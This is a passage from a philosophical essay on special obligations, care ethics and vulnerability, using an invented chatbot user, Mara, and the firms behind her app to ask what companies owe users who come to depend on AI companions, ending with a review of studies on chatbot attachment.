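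Abizadeh and Gilabert (2006), in *Is There a Genuine Tension Between Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism and Special Responsibilities?*, explain that for Scheffler, a relationship gives a person special responsibilities only if she has good reason to value it, whether or not she does. A wife may wrongly think she must honour her relationship with an abusive husband. Even a good relationship gives her only what Scheffler calls "presumptively decisive reasons", which other moral reasons can outweigh.

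The main difficulty is saying which relationships create special responsibilities. In the encyclopedia's example, the organisers of a reading group declare everyone in one part of town a member. Belonging would be good for a well-read resident and for her neighbours, so she seems to have reason to value her membership, yet she does nothing wrong by staying at home. Abizadeh and Gilabert raise a different problem. They agree that friendship is valuable for its own sake, but argue that its value depends on its being part of a good human life, and that it creates responsibilities only within certain moral limits. If they are right, the relationship alone can't fully explain the responsibilities.

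The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin bases such obligations on membership of what he calls a *true community*. Its members must regard their responsibilities as special to the group, owed by each member to every other, and arising from a general concern for one another's well-being. They must also believe that the group's practices show equal concern for all its members. A family might meet these conditions without anyone having chosen to belong to it, but a white supremacist organisation might meet them too. A defender of Dworkin can say that the organisation's members do have obligations to each other, which justice always outweighs. But it is hard to see why a shared commitment to mistreating other people should create any obligation.

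Michael Hardimon addresses this problem in his account of roles such as citizen, sister or bus driver. He holds that a role's function determines what its occupant has to do, and that an unchosen role binds her only if it is *reflectively acceptable*, meaning that on reflection she would judge it meaningful, rational or good. This excludes the white supremacists, if people reflect well. But then the role's goodness seems to matter, and her imagined judgement adds nothing. A role can also be good without binding people whom others put in it, as the reading group example shows.

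In *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (1996), a reply to Hardimon, Simmons defends a version of the standard voluntarist view of roles and says it is standard because "it is true". Horton, in *In Defence of Associative Political Obligations*, answers that many of Simmons's criticisms of unchosen political obligations assume that obligations must be voluntary. This is a fair complaint, since that assumption needs an argument if it is to persuade anyone who doubts it. But Horton's reply doesn't explain why the residents can ignore the reading group, which voluntarism explains easily.

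These accounts cover parts of family life and friendship that Goodin finds difficult, but they apply less well to Mara. She has little reason to value her relationship with her insurer for its own sake, and she and the three firms are not much of a community. Hardimon's account of roles is more useful. A man who takes a job as a bus driver can't agree to drive the bus but not to look out for pedestrians, because that is part of driving a bus. If Firm B chose the role of adviser, it may similarly have taken on more responsibilities than it wrote into the terms.

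### The people outside

The father who paid for his daughter's piano lessons faced the distributive objection, which Scheffler develops on behalf of people outside the relationship. Scheffler imagines three people with no ties to one another, here called Iris, Tom and Carl. Iris and Tom then join what he calls the In Group, and Carl does not. In an example with invented numbers, each of the three has ten hours a week to spend helping the other two and at first divides them equally.

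| Arrangement | Help Iris and Tom each receive | Help Carl receives |
|---|---|---|
| Before the group exists | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Iris and Tom each give the other 8 of their 10 hours | 13 hours | 4 hours |
| Iris and Tom each give the other 3 extra hours | 13 hours | 10 hours |

Carl divides his time equally in every row, but in the second row he loses six hours of help because Iris and Tom joined a group. They already had the pleasure of belonging to it, and now they get a further advantage from morality.

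The last row fits Ross's reply that special obligations are something extra. The encyclopedia adds that insiders also give something in return for what they get. Iris now gives thirteen hours and receives thirteen, while Carl gives ten and receives ten, so perhaps nobody has gained unfairly. But *Families, Nations and Strangers* explains that a critic would reject this accounting because helping people one is close to is one of the great rewards of social life. Iris's extra three hours may therefore be more of a luxury than a burden.

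Voluntarists face this objection too. Iris and Tom agreed to favour each other, but Carl didn't agree to this. Voluntarists might answer that close relationships require such commitments, and that morality must allow people to have close relationships. Scheffler points out that this would show only that Iris *may* put Tom first, not that she *must*. Carl's interests would still count against putting Tom first.

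A duty based on vulnerability avoids the simplest form of the objection. Tom gains no claim on Iris just by joining a group, and if Carl falls ill when only she can help, she has to help him. But relationships make people vulnerable to each other. Once Tom confides in Iris and counts on her, he gains claims to her protection that Carl lacks. Someone with no friends may depend on nobody in particular, and Goodin then has to appeal to the responsibilities of groups or officials to explain who must protect him.

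How serious this objection is depends on what the duty requires. Carl loses nothing if Iris must keep Tom's secrets, but he may go without her time if she must give it to Tom. Similarly, Mara's neighbour, who isn't insured with C and has never used the app, can't complain if the firms must prevent the app from harming Mara, because the neighbour was never exposed to that danger. But suppose C had to go on paying for an adviser because Mara had come to rely on one. The neighbour might need an adviser more, and could fairly ask why Mara's reliance should count for more than her own need. A vulnerability-based duty therefore escapes the objection when it protects people from harm that the relationship makes possible, but not when it guarantees them further benefits.

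### What is left for consent to do

Even if Mara's vulnerability grounds the firms' duty, consent can still affect it. On a mixed account like the one in *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, her vulnerability could explain why somebody must protect her, and an agreement could settle some details of that duty.

Consent can sometimes *release* a person from the duty. A competent patient can send her nurse away, and Mara can tell the firms to stop checking on her. Only the person whom the duty protects can grant the release, so a firm can't free itself by announcing that it accepts no responsibility. The release must also be voluntary. If Firm B told Mara to give up its protection or lose the app, her agreement would count for less the more she depended on the app.

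An agreement can also limit the duty if it changes what the person relies on. Suppose Mara mentions chest pain, and the app immediately shows a warning that it can't assess emergencies, with the number for an ambulance. She can then turn to someone who can help, which makes her less vulnerable to Firm B's mistakes and reduces what the firm has to do. If the same warning appears only in terms she has never read, she is as vulnerable as before and the firm's duty is just as strong.

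Finally, agreements can *specify* what protection involves. Mara and Firm B could agree that the app will alert her sister if Mara talks about harming herself, or that the firm will give her three months' notice and a copy of her conversations before it closes the service. Her vulnerability may require the firm to give reasonable notice, but it doesn't determine whether that means two months or three.

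## Care ethics and duties that fall on people without choice

A home carer can keep an old man fed, clean and safe without noticing that he hates the soup and would like to sit by the window. On Goodin's principle she has done most of what she owes him, since he has come to no harm. Care ethicists think she owes him more. Their feminist school of moral philosophy grew out of the psychologist Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982), and it begins from relationships in which one person needs help and another gives it. The two are seldom equals, and often neither chose the other.

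### What care adds to protection

In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, Kittay (2011) explains that "care" can mean a kind of work, an attitude or a virtue. Someone can do the work without the attitude, but Kittay thinks it won't be good care, because a carer who isn't open to the other person won't understand what that person needs.

Kittay writes partly from experience. Her daughter Sesha can't speak, and can't walk without help, but loves music, baths, good food and company. A review of Kittay's book *Love's Labor* (1999) in The New York Review of Books distinguishes the washing, feeding and dressing that Sesha must have from the companionship and love she needs to flourish. Goodin would have to stretch the word "harm" to cover leaving her clean and fed but alone all day, much as he would to explain why a friend should be glad at good news. Kittay can simply say that a carer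 is responsible for how well Sesha's life goes.

Kittay also holds that an offer of help counts as care only if the person can take it up. For example, giving a leaflet about benefits to a man who can't read isn't care. Her later article *Two Dogmas of Moral Theory?* (Kittay 2016) calls care a "success term", meaning that a carer who tries hard but doesn't help the other person flourish hasn't cared in the full sense. A nurse can therefore fail to care in this sense because her patient refuses all help. Kittay doesn't blame the nurse, since her duty is to try as best she can. That seems right, because otherwise whether the nurse acted well would depend on the patient's mood.

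To find out what someone needs, a carer usually has to ask. Payson (2019), in *Caring for Structural Vulnerabilities*, explains that care ethicists let the carer question what a person says she needs, but only to help her clarify it, not to replace her view with the carer's own. Clifford (2013), in *When Care and Violence Converge*, draws on the philosopher Judith Butler to question how far anyone can know another person's needs. This doubt is a good reason to keep asking, and to be wary of carers who feel sure they know what would make somebody flourish. Many disabled people are tired of such carers.

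Suppose Mara tells the app most nights that she can't sleep, and it always gives her the number of a helpline. If she never rings it, a care ethicist would want Firm B to notice and try something else. Making the firm responsible for whether her life goes well is a much bigger step. Few people would want their bank to have that responsibility, and a firm that tried to meet it would need to know a great deal about her.

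### Where care ethicists disagree

Nel Noddings is the furthest from Goodin. According to Lanoix's *Who Cares?* (2015), she objects to universal moral principles because a principle can cover many cases only if they are sufficiently alike, and treating them as alike leaves out whatever made each one a moral problem. Goodin uses a single principle for parents, doctors and governments, so Noddings would presumably think he leaves out a lot.

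Virginia Held gives justice a larger place. As Payson reports her view, people should pursue international justice within the "wider and deeper context" of care, which doesn't replace principles of justice. The political theorist Joan Tronto divides good care into attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. One can use her list to criticise a hospital or a ministry as easily as a parent. Kittay names all three women among the writers who have applied care ethics to public policy, so their disagreement isn't about whether care belongs only in the home.

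Kittay keeps Goodin's vulnerability model and tries to repair it, but like Noddings, she wants to draw the standards of care from the practice of caring. Lanoix describes Kittay's thought experiment about an adult and an infant alone on a desert island. People who don't know which of the two they will be have to decide what the adult owes the infant, and what the infant will later owe the adult. Kittay thinks they can decide well only if they draw on the care they have known. If they reasoned purely as egoists, they might let the adult eat the infant.

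Lanoix objects that Kittay doesn't explain how someone who has never known good care could work out what it requires. Goodin's principle is useful here because a man who grew up without affection may not know how to comfort a baby, but he can see that it will die if he walks away.

### Who looks after the carer

In *Love's Labor*, Kittay uses the term *dependency work* for looking after people who can't manage without it, and calls the person cared for the *charge*. Her main claim is that this work makes the worker vulnerable too. A woman who looks after a severely disabled son has to put his needs before her own for most of the day. She can't easily hold a full-time job, so she relies on someone else for money, such as her husband or the state. If she and her husband quarrel, he can threaten to leave, and she has no income to fall back on. She can't make the same threat because her son would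 suffer, so taking her duty to him seriously weakens her position towards her husband.

Kittay concludes that other people owe support to the carer. Her model is the doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. The baby can't return his mother's care, and the mother may never return the doula's, but everyone needed such care once, and most people will need it again. Kittay calls these arrangements *nested dependencies*, and holds that supporting them is one of the main purposes of society. She criticizes the political philosopher John Rawls for overlooking this dependence when he treats citizens as free, equal and able to cooperate throughout their lives. Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, *9.a.1. Kittay's critique of Rawls*, compare his approach to designing justice for a world that contains only healthy adults of working age.

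Goodin could accept much of this, since the mother is vulnerable to her husband and to the officials who decide on her allowance. But Kittay's argument also covers a carer who is coping well. She is doing work that somebody had to do, and it would be unfair to leave her with the whole burden just because she can bear it.

*Private Dependence, Public Personhood* (2014) objects that nested obligations create a two-tiered system of justice, in which care between a carer and her charge is a private matter that comes before politics. If the state helps a disabled son only by helping his mother, he has nowhere to turn when she treats him badly. The article proposes starting from the disabled person's own membership of the political community, which seems compatible with supporting the carer as well.

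Another worry is that talk of duty may keep women in work they never chose. In *Dependency and Equality*, Wu contrasts Kittay with the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who stresses voluntary care. Wu sides with Kittay, arguing that people who answer an urgent need they didn't choose show moral maturity. They may well, but a society can admire them and still leave them exhausted, so Wu holds that it must give them full support. Even that support can shift the burden to someone else. In *The Moral Harm of the Global Heart Transplant* (2014), Kittay describes how wealthy countries ease their shortage of care by hiring migrant women, whose home countries then face a "care deficit".

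### The wounded master

Kittay takes her hardest case from Margaret Walker's novel *Jubilee*. Jim, an enslaved house servant, has gone to the front with Johnny, the heir to the plantation. Johnny is now dying of his wounds and can't get home without Jim. Jim decides to carry Johnny back to his mother and then leave for good.

Johnny depends entirely on Jim. Goodin holds that the origin of that dependence makes no difference. If so, Jim must look after Johnny, even if this is Jim's one chance to escape. Kittay finds this conclusion "bizarre" and thinks that either the vulnerability model is wrong or something in it must release Jim.

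According to Kittay, Goodin answers that people are vulnerable to their own choices as well as to other people's. Jim's freedom depends on what Jim does now, so his duty to himself may outweigh his duty to Johnny. Kittay replies that the parents of a small child must often put the child's needs before their own, and that a dying man is just as helpless. If Jim may put himself first when a parent may not, the reason must be the injustice of slavery, which Goodin has said is irrelevant.

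Goodin could say that a lifetime of freedom matters far more than anything most parents give up. That is true, but it makes Jim's release from the duty depend on how much he would lose by helping. If nursing Johnny would take a week and leave Jim's chances of escape unchanged, Goodin would have to say that Jim owes his master the week.

In a 2015 book on moral failure, Lisa Tessman argues instead that some duties remain binding even when a person can't fulfil them. If Jim owes something both to himself and to Johnny, he may be right to escape, but he still leaves a duty unmet. This view gives weight to Johnny's suffering, but it also means that Jim has failed the man who enslaved him. Kittay replies that any failure here belongs to the system that allowed slavery.

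Kittay herself holds that when injustice and coercion put someone in the position of helper, the position is "effectively vacated". The vulnerability model assigns a duty to an agent who is well placed to meet a need. Slavery takes away Jim's agency, so no agent occupies that position. Johnny's need remains, and perhaps somebody should meet it, but Jim has no duty to do so.

The claim about agency is hard to accept, because Jim plainly makes a decision, and quite a subtle one. The claim would also release him from too many duties. If another enslaved man lay wounded beside Johnny, Jim would surely have some duty to him, although slavery had brought Jim there in the same way. Kittay gives a better reason when she says that Johnny lost any moral claim to Jim's care by making him a slave. This releases Jim from his duty to Johnny but not from his duty to the other man.

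It is less clear whether Johnny loses every claim. Kittay allows that Jim may respond to him as one human to another, especially after years of nursing the family and watching the children grow up. But she doubts that even this relationship exists while one treats the other as property. She thinks a master who could reliably promise Jim his freedom on the spot would have a claim on him.

A more ordinary case suggests that she goes slightly too far. If a mugger has a heart attack during a robbery, his victim should probably still call an ambulance once she is safe. She owes him the help she would owe anyone, even though he has no special claim on her. Jim may likewise have a natural duty to give Johnny water or call a doctor. But natural duties to help have limits, and few people think anyone must give up their freedom to help a stranger.

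### When the dependant has done nothing wrong

In *Moral Failure*, a reply to Kittay and other critics, Tessman (2016) largely concedes the point about Jim. She agrees that someone who wrongs a helper may forfeit that helper's care, but she doesn't agree that coercion cancels the duty when the person in need is an innocent third party.

Tessman takes her argument from the philosopher Anja Karnein. In one example, two children are drowning, and one of the two swimmers nearby walks away. This is unfair to the swimmer who stays, but the children haven't treated her unfairly, so she must try to save both. Tessman adds a harsher example, in which a man manipulates a woman into having a child, abuses her, and keeps her so short of money that she can feed the child only by going without things she needs. He owes them both reparations, but if nobody else can care for the child, the mother still has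 a duty to do so. Between her and the child, the father's conduct counts as bad luck. Tessman accepts that the mother may be right to put her own needs first, but thinks she will then have failed the child.

Tessman and Kittay still disagree about whether Primo Levi was responsible for people he couldn't help. After the Nazis had abandoned Auschwitz, Levi heard a man from his home town among the prisoners dying of dysentery and, though weak himself, tried to help him. The others then begged for help too, and he couldn't help them all. Tessman thinks they had a claim on him that he could not avoid failing. She doesn't blame him, and distinguishes the pain of such a failure from guilt. Kittay thinks he felt responsible but wasn't, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. She compares him to herself as a young woman, when she felt responsible for what her parents had suffered in the Holocaust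 before she was born.

Kittay is more convincing than Tessman about what Levi owed. Tessman is right that it would be chilling if he had felt nothing, but grief can explain that without supposing he had a duty he couldn't fulfill. Tannenbaum offers another possibility in *Moral Responsibility without Wrongdoing or Blame*, arguing that a person can be morally responsible for failing to aid someone without having acted wrongly.

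In *Objectionable Obligations*, Moreau argues that a person can have a real duty and also a moral complaint about having it, when the duty comes from an injustice that continues to taint it. Her main example is women whom society leaves to do most of the caring. They can't abandon the children and elderly relatives who depend on them, but they may be entitled to compensation, and a government that left them to cope alone is in no position to blame them if they fall short. Other people may acquire a duty to change the arrangement.

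The complaint can even affect how a person may carry out the duty. Moreau describes Métis families in Canada who hid their Indigenous origins so that the authorities wouldn't take their children away to residential schools. They had to live a lie for their children's sake, but not completely. They kept dancing the traditional jig at home because it moves only the legs, so to a policeman walking past the window they seemed to be standing still.

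Payson warns that concentrating on present needs can protect the people who caused them. A minister who says that paid breaks for carers aren't feasible makes it sound as if the matter is outside anyone's control. Payson borrows a test from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, imagining the speaker making the claim directly to the people it affects. If the minister said this to an exhausted mother, he would be telling her something closer to the fact that the government has decided not to pay for the breaks.

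### When the helper created the dependence

Goodin's claim that the history of a dependent relationship doesn't matter fails when the dependant has coerced the helper. A helper may also owe more than a bystander if she made the other person dependent, particularly if she did so for her own gain.

Suppose a company supplies a village with free piped water until people let their wells collapse, then starts to charge. One day the pipe breaks. A lorry driver passing through with a tank of water should give people enough to drink, but he can fairly ask why the job falls to him, and he may leave once nobody is in danger. The company can't fairly ask that, and it seems to owe the village a supply until the wells work again, even at considerable cost to itself.

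Goodin could attribute this to the company's greater ability to help. But suppose a rival company has an equally good pipe and could supply the village just as cheaply. Both could protect the villagers equally well, yet it still seems that the first company should pay, so the difference in responsibility must come from what it did.

Goodin might call this extra duty compensation for a wrong, as he can when a companion has pushed the climber. That explanation works if the company hid its plan to charge, but less well if it was open about its prices and the villagers were glad to stop carrying buckets. Like many respectable organisations, a dialysis clinic makes people dependent and earns money from it, and nobody thinks it should pay damages for keeping its patients alive. Still, it can't close on Friday and say that their need for treatment on Monday is no more its responsibility than anyone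 else's. So a party that creates dependence for gain can owe more than a bystander even if it has done nothing wrong, because the burden didn't fall on it by chance. If it also deceived people or removed their alternatives, it owes them repair as well.

Mara hasn't coerced anyone, so she has forfeited nothing. If Firm B designed the app to make her need it and keep paying, the firm resembles the water company. If it built something useful and she came to rely on it, the firm is more like the clinic, and it still can't treat her reliance as bad luck. The small firm with the recipe app, whose users began asking about chest pain on their own, is closer to the lorry driver.

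## Which kinds of vulnerability create a duty

Mara is vulnerable to the three firms behind her app, but also to her dentist, the upstairs neighbour whose bath might overflow, and every driver on her road. If each of them had a special obligation to protect her, almost everybody would owe one to almost everybody else. Anyone who bases duties on vulnerability therefore has to say which kinds of vulnerability create them.

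### Everyone or only some people

The American legal theorist Martha Fineman thinks we should not single out some people as vulnerable. Her article *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008) describes vulnerability as universal and constant, since everyone has a body and relies on families, employers, schools and hospitals. In *What Vulnerability Theory Is and Is Not*, Fineman adds that nobody should call one person more vulnerable than another, even when comparing a child with an adult. People differ instead in their *resilience*, the capacity to cope that they get from institutions and relationships. If two women each break a leg, the one with savings and sick pay may be back at work in six weeks, while the one without them may lose her flat. On Fineman's view, they were equally vulnerable, and we should ask why the law left the second woman with so little to fall back on.

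This makes the duty mainly the state's. In *Understanding the Duty to Care*, Fineman argues that the state is responsible for designing and monitoring institutions that respond to human vulnerability. She prefers this to an individual right to care. In *Vulnerability and Inevitable Inequality* (2017), she accepts that some relationships, such as those between parents and children or employers and employees, are bound to be unequal, and wants the law to define their limits carefully. A legislator could take this as a reason to regulate companion apps. But Fineman's argument leaves open whether Firm B owes Mara anything if the legislator does nothing, and why Firm B should answer for bad advice when her dentist shouldn't.

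Critics complain that a feature everybody shares can't help anyone set priorities. If a clinic has ten beds and thirty patients, knowing that all thirty are vulnerable doesn't help it decide whom to admit. Fineman could tell the clinic to start with the least resilient, which is sensible advice. But "least resilient" then ranks patients just as "most vulnerable" would, and the clinic still has to work out who they are.

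Research ethics has usually identified vulnerable people by listing groups. A US commission wrote the Belmont Report (1979) after government researchers had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated in the Tuskegee study. The report named racial minorities, the economically disadvantaged, the very sick and people in institutions as groups that need special attention. The lists have since grown. Schroeder and Gefenas (2009), in *Vulnerability: Too Vague and Too Broad?*, reproduce a list of the groups in international guidelines, which includes pregnant women, nomads, the unemployed and healthy volunteers. They also quote the objection that "if everyone is vulnerable, no one is entitled to special protection".

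Labels also misdescribe people. Schroeder and Gefenas borrow an example from the bioethicist David Resnik, in which a guideline that treats all research subjects in developing countries as vulnerable gives a rich businessman in a South African city the same protections as a villager in Ethiopia. Rogers and colleagues note that when ethics committees protect pregnant women by excluding them from trials, doctors have less evidence about how to treat them. Jackie Leach Scully, in the collection by Mackenzie and colleagues, describes how non-disabled people assume that a disabled person who is vulnerable in one part of life is vulnerable in every part. A waiter does this if he asks a wheelchair user's sister what her brother would like to eat.

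Bagnoli, in *Vulnerability and the Incompleteness of Practical Reason*, worries that such labels suggest inferiority and invite paternalism. She defends attention to the vulnerability all humans share, partly because particular kinds of vulnerability depend on it. People can catch a virus, for example, only because they have bodies that a virus can affect. That is true, but helping people still requires knowing their particular vulnerabilities, just as a doctor needs to know who has the virus.

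Schroeder and Gefenas offer a more precise test. A person is vulnerable if she faces a significant probability of an identifiable harm and substantially lacks the ability or the means to protect herself. People in Cologne aren't vulnerable to malaria, because there is none there to catch, and a traveller who can afford the right tablets can protect himself. The authors apply the test to two studies. In one, healthy British volunteers try out a new AIDS vaccine, and in the other, Kenyan sex workers let researchers use their blood samples for genetic research. Schroeder and Gefenas check for four kinds of harm:

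- a bad balance of risks and benefits
- a breach of confidentiality
- invalid consent
- no access to whatever the research produces

The sex workers and the volunteers each face two of the harms. If the groups swapped studies, the sex workers would face three and the volunteers only one, though each group's label would stay the same.

This test suits Goodin's question of who is vulnerable to whom, and with respect to what. Sorting customers into "lonely" and "not lonely" would not help Firm B much. The firm has more reason to protect Mara from a wrong answer about her tablets than from a mistaken charge on her card, because she can read a bank statement but may be unable to spot the wrong answer.

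### Three sources of vulnerability

Rogers and colleagues want to keep what is right in both approaches, and distinguish three overlapping kinds of vulnerability by their source.

*Inherent* vulnerability comes from having a human body, needs and feelings. Everyone can go hungry or lose someone they love, although age, health and disability affect how badly this harms them.

*Situational* vulnerability comes from a person's circumstances. In one published example, a flood drives a family out of its home. If the family has insurance and lives in a rich country, it may spend several weeks in emergency accommodation and then recover. In a poor country with little public help, the same flood may leave the family permanently vulnerable.

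*Pathogenic* vulnerability comes from abusive or unjust relationships and institutions, and sometimes from protective measures that backfire. For example, some carers sexually abuse the people with cognitive disabilities who depend on them. Someone is at fault for this exposure to abuse, though not for the need for care.

Rogers and colleagues also distinguish *dispositional* vulnerability, which is a standing possibility, from *occurrent* vulnerability, which is present now. Everyone is dispositionally vulnerable to starvation, for example, but only people who have nothing to eat this week are occurrently vulnerable to it. They hold that we should support people who are occurrently vulnerable and reduce the risk that others will become so.

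Mara could be vulnerable in all three ways. Like anyone, she needs company. Suppose she started using the app after moving to a city where she knew nobody, and Firm B then designed it to discourage her from making friends. Nobody can remove her need for company, and a neighbour or a local choir might help her settle in more than any of the firms could. But only Firm B can stop the app from isolating her, and it has no excuse for not doing so. The taxonomy therefore takes into account how a vulnerability arose, which Goodin leaves out.

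To decide whose claim comes first, Rogers and colleagues turn to *vital needs*. A person can't escape these needs, and if nobody meets them, she will be seriously harmed or unable to flourish. Some depend on her situation, such as a deaf defendant's need for an interpreter in court. Rogers and colleagues also criticize Goodin for aiming only to protect people, since a duty to protect can become an excuse to take over their decisions. They think help should build up a person's ability to run her own life wherever possible.

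### Whether vulnerability creates the duty or only reveals it

Mackenzie and colleagues ask whether vulnerability itself creates obligations or only signals obligations that come from harm or need. In 1985 Goodin thought it created them. According to Rogers and colleagues, the bioethicist Samia Hurst thinks it doesn't create obligations but helps ethics committees notice which wrongs might occur and who has a duty to avoid them.

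In *The role of vulnerability in Kantian ethics*, Formosa uses Immanuel Kant's Formula of Humanity to develop a view close to Hurst's. This principle requires us always to treat each person's humanity, meaning their rational capacities, as an end and never merely as a means. Vulnerability is relevant to this principle in two ways.

We need to know what human beings are vulnerable to before we can say what the principle requires of us. Human reason depends on a body, so a person who ruins her body for a passing desire also damages her reason. Kant remarks that if we could move from one body to another, as we move between countries, we could do as we liked with our bodies. Formosa cites the philosopher Barbara Herman, who says that angels who needed nothing would not belong to our community of mutual aid.

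Second, some people are more vulnerable than others. Formosa holds that this creates no new *perfect duties*, which are duties to do or avoid some specific act. If Mary is easier to deceive than Michael, we have the same duty not to deceive either. But the duty to Mary is more onerous, because fulfilling it may take more effort and we may feel more tempted to break it. For example, a researcher needs consent from every competent subject, but may have to use plainer language and allow more time for a subject who finds the consent form hard to follow.

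On this account, Firm B must not mislead Mara or anyone else who uses the app. A short notice that the app makes mistakes might be enough for a man who asks it for film recommendations. But Mara trusts its replies as she would a confidant's, so the firm may have to warn her more clearly and more often.

Formosa can also explain why it is wrong to exploit people who depend on you. He imagines the owner of the only food store in a town cut off by floods, who charges a thousand times the old price. The customers agree to pay and are better off for buying, but the owner wrongs them by dictating terms they can't reasonably refuse. Firm B would do something similar, on a smaller scale, if it found out which users had confided in it most and tripled their fees.

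Formosa's account is less demanding about failures to help. For Kant, helping others is an *imperfect duty*, which requires people to make others' happiness one of their goals but leaves them much freedom over when and how. A walker who finds a climber with a broken leg might therefore say that she needn't help him because she already volunteers at a soup kitchen on Sundays. Kantians can reply that someone who walks past him hasn't really adopted the goal of helping people. That may be right, but Goodin explains more directly why she must help him now.

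Goodin's principle seems to produce duties that nobody has. Suppose a baker opens a shop across the road from an older bakery, whose owner may lose his livelihood. The owner is vulnerable to his new competitor, but few people think the newcomer must protect him from competition. If the newcomer smashed the owner's ovens, though, he would plainly wrong him. The owner could lose his livelihood to the same person either way, so the difference must lie in what the newcomer does to him.

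The bakery example suggests that vulnerability isn't enough to create a duty. Need isn't enough either, since a hungry man's need for food is the same whoever is standing next to him, and so doesn't determine who should feed him. It seems best to say that need, harm or respect for persons supplies the reason to protect someone, and that her vulnerability to a particular agent helps to show who has to act on it. Mara might be disappointed if her app became less witty, and only Firm B could prevent that, but she has no vital need for wit and the firm does her no wrong by making the app duller.

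### Measuring dependence

Dependence comes in degrees, and the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed a way to compare them. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, holds that B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A helps to provide, and falls as it becomes easier for B to get it elsewhere. He defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and sets it equal to B's dependence on A:

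P(A over B) = D(B on A)

Power in this sense exists within a particular relationship. A bank manager may have a lot of power over a borrower and none over her own landlord. She has power over the borrower even if she never uses it.

Emerson says only whether each factor raises or lowers dependence, and leaves the exact function to empirical research. The simplest choice is to divide want by availability. In the invented figures below, both run from 1 to 10. An availability of 1 means a person can get the thing nowhere else, and 10 means she can get it anywhere. Leo is the man who asks the same app for film recommendations.

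| Who depends on whom | Want | Availability elsewhere | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara on Firm B | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Leo on Firm B | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Firm B on Mara, or on Leo | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

Firm B barely needs either of them, because it can replace one subscriber with another. Emerson calls the difference between the two sides' power a *power advantage*. Firm B's is 2.9 over Mara and 0.15 over Leo, though both use the same product on the same terms. If the firm doubled its fee, Leo would probably leave and Mara would probably pay. The exact figures mean little, however, because they depend on the formula. Subtracting availability from want would also show Mara to be more dependent than Leo, but not twelve times as dependent.

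Emerson counts how hard it is to switch as part of availability. Mara's availability score is 3 because a rival app could advise her just as well, but she would have to tell it everything again. If Firm B let her take her conversations with her, the score might rise to 6. Her dependence would then fall by half, to 1.5, even though she wanted advice as much as before.

Emerson thinks an unequal relationship can become more balanced in four ways. The weaker party can find alternatives or come to want less from the stronger one. The stronger party can come to want more from the weaker one or lose its own alternatives, which happens when weaker parties form a coalition. If all of Firm B's subscribers threatened to leave together, it would have nobody to replace them with. Its want would be 10 and its availability 1, so its dependence on them would be 10.

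People also adapt to unequal relationships by changing their values so that the other side's demands hurt less. Emerson calls this *cost reduction*, and it leaves the relationship just as unequal. Mara might decide that she never cared much about privacy and happily accept new terms, but Firm B would have as much power over her as before.

### What the formula leaves out

Emerson measures what people want, which can be very different from what they need. A collector who longs for a rare stamp that only one dealer owns might score 9 for want and 1 for availability, so his dependence is 9, three times Mara's. The dealer can charge a very high price, but has hardly any duty to protect the collector from disappointment. A man who doesn't care about taking his blood pressure tablets might score 1 for want and, with only one other pharmacy in reach, 2 for availability. His dependence on his pharmacist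 is just 0.5, though he could have a stroke without the tablets. A measure of dependence meant to guide duties must also account for vital needs.

People can also be wrong about how much they depend on something. Emerson's definition allows for this because it includes rewards that people get from a relationship without being aware of them, which a questionnaire would miss. Mara might give the app 4 out of 10 because she thinks of it as a convenience, then find out how much she needs it when it goes down for a week. Or she might give it 9 and hardly miss it. The formula also doesn't account for how the dependence arose, so it gives the same result whether Firm B built something useful or set out to make her need it.

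Finally, Emerson's formula has to be applied to one goal at a time, so a single score can leave out some of what a person is exposed to. Suppose a man told the app about an affair and deleted his account a year ago. He no longer wants its advice, so his dependence on it for advice is close to zero. But he badly wants his old messages to stay secret, and only Firm B can ensure that while they are on its servers. With a want of 8 and an availability of 1, his dependence for that goal is 8. Emerson uses "dependence" very broadly, and most people would call the man vulnerable to the firm but no longer dependent on it. Either way, Firm B has to take more care to protect him from a leak than to protect Leo, who pays every month but has only told it which films he likes.

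## How people come to depend on AI systems

Mara is invented, but researchers have studied many people who use chatbots much as she does. Together, their studies suggest a common path. Someone tells a chatbot about herself, it uses what she said in later replies, and she gets into the habit of going back. She may grow attached to it, and may then find it hard to leave. None of the studies below follows the same people along the whole path, and many people who confide in a chatbot never get far along it.

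### Disclosure, memory and habit

People often confide in a chatbot because it is easier than confiding in a person, and they can find it useful without mistaking it for a human. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, collected posts from 260 Reddit communities, used a language model to pick out those that teenagers had probably written, and analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. One writer liked getting support at once instead of waiting for permission or an appointment. Another tried out new pronouns with a chatbot because it felt less awkward than trying them with a person.

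Chatbots become more personal as people tell them about themselves. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had begun romantic relationships with AI companions, which are chatbots used for lasting social or emotional relationships. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman said that the more her companion learned about her, the more she cared about it, until it was no longer just a tool to her. Another was moved when hers brought up a small detail she had mentioned days before.

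Memory also makes it harder to switch to another product. On Emerson's measure, letting Mara take her conversations with her was supposed to halve her dependence. One Reddit user copied old conversations into a new account to keep the same characters, but another thought that a character rebuilt on a different service wouldn't feel like the same companion. If Mara felt that way, a copy of her conversations would reduce her dependence by less than half.

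Researchers rarely meet people before they start using AI systems, which makes it hard to study how the habit forms. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 American adults who already used the companion apps Replika or Character.AI. People who thought their companion was better able to plan, remember and communicate tended to feel more as if they were with a friend, engage with it more and report more attachment. But everyone answered all the questions at one time, so the survey can't establish which came first.

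Hwang and colleagues then asked 110 of these users to chat once a week, for four weeks, with a plain chatbot that kept a record of earlier sessions. In the first week, participants rated their attachment to it 0.30 points lower than to their own companion, on a seven-point scale. The gap grew to 0.79 in the second week, perhaps because the novelty had worn off, and shrank to 0.24 by the fourth. Participants still expected to miss the new chatbot less than their own companion if they lost it.

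This effect is striking because it appeared after only a few sessions with a plain chatbot. But only 84 people were left by the fourth week, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to drop out. All of them already had an AI companion, and their view of it predicted their view of the new chatbot. People who had never used a companion might have reacted quite differently.

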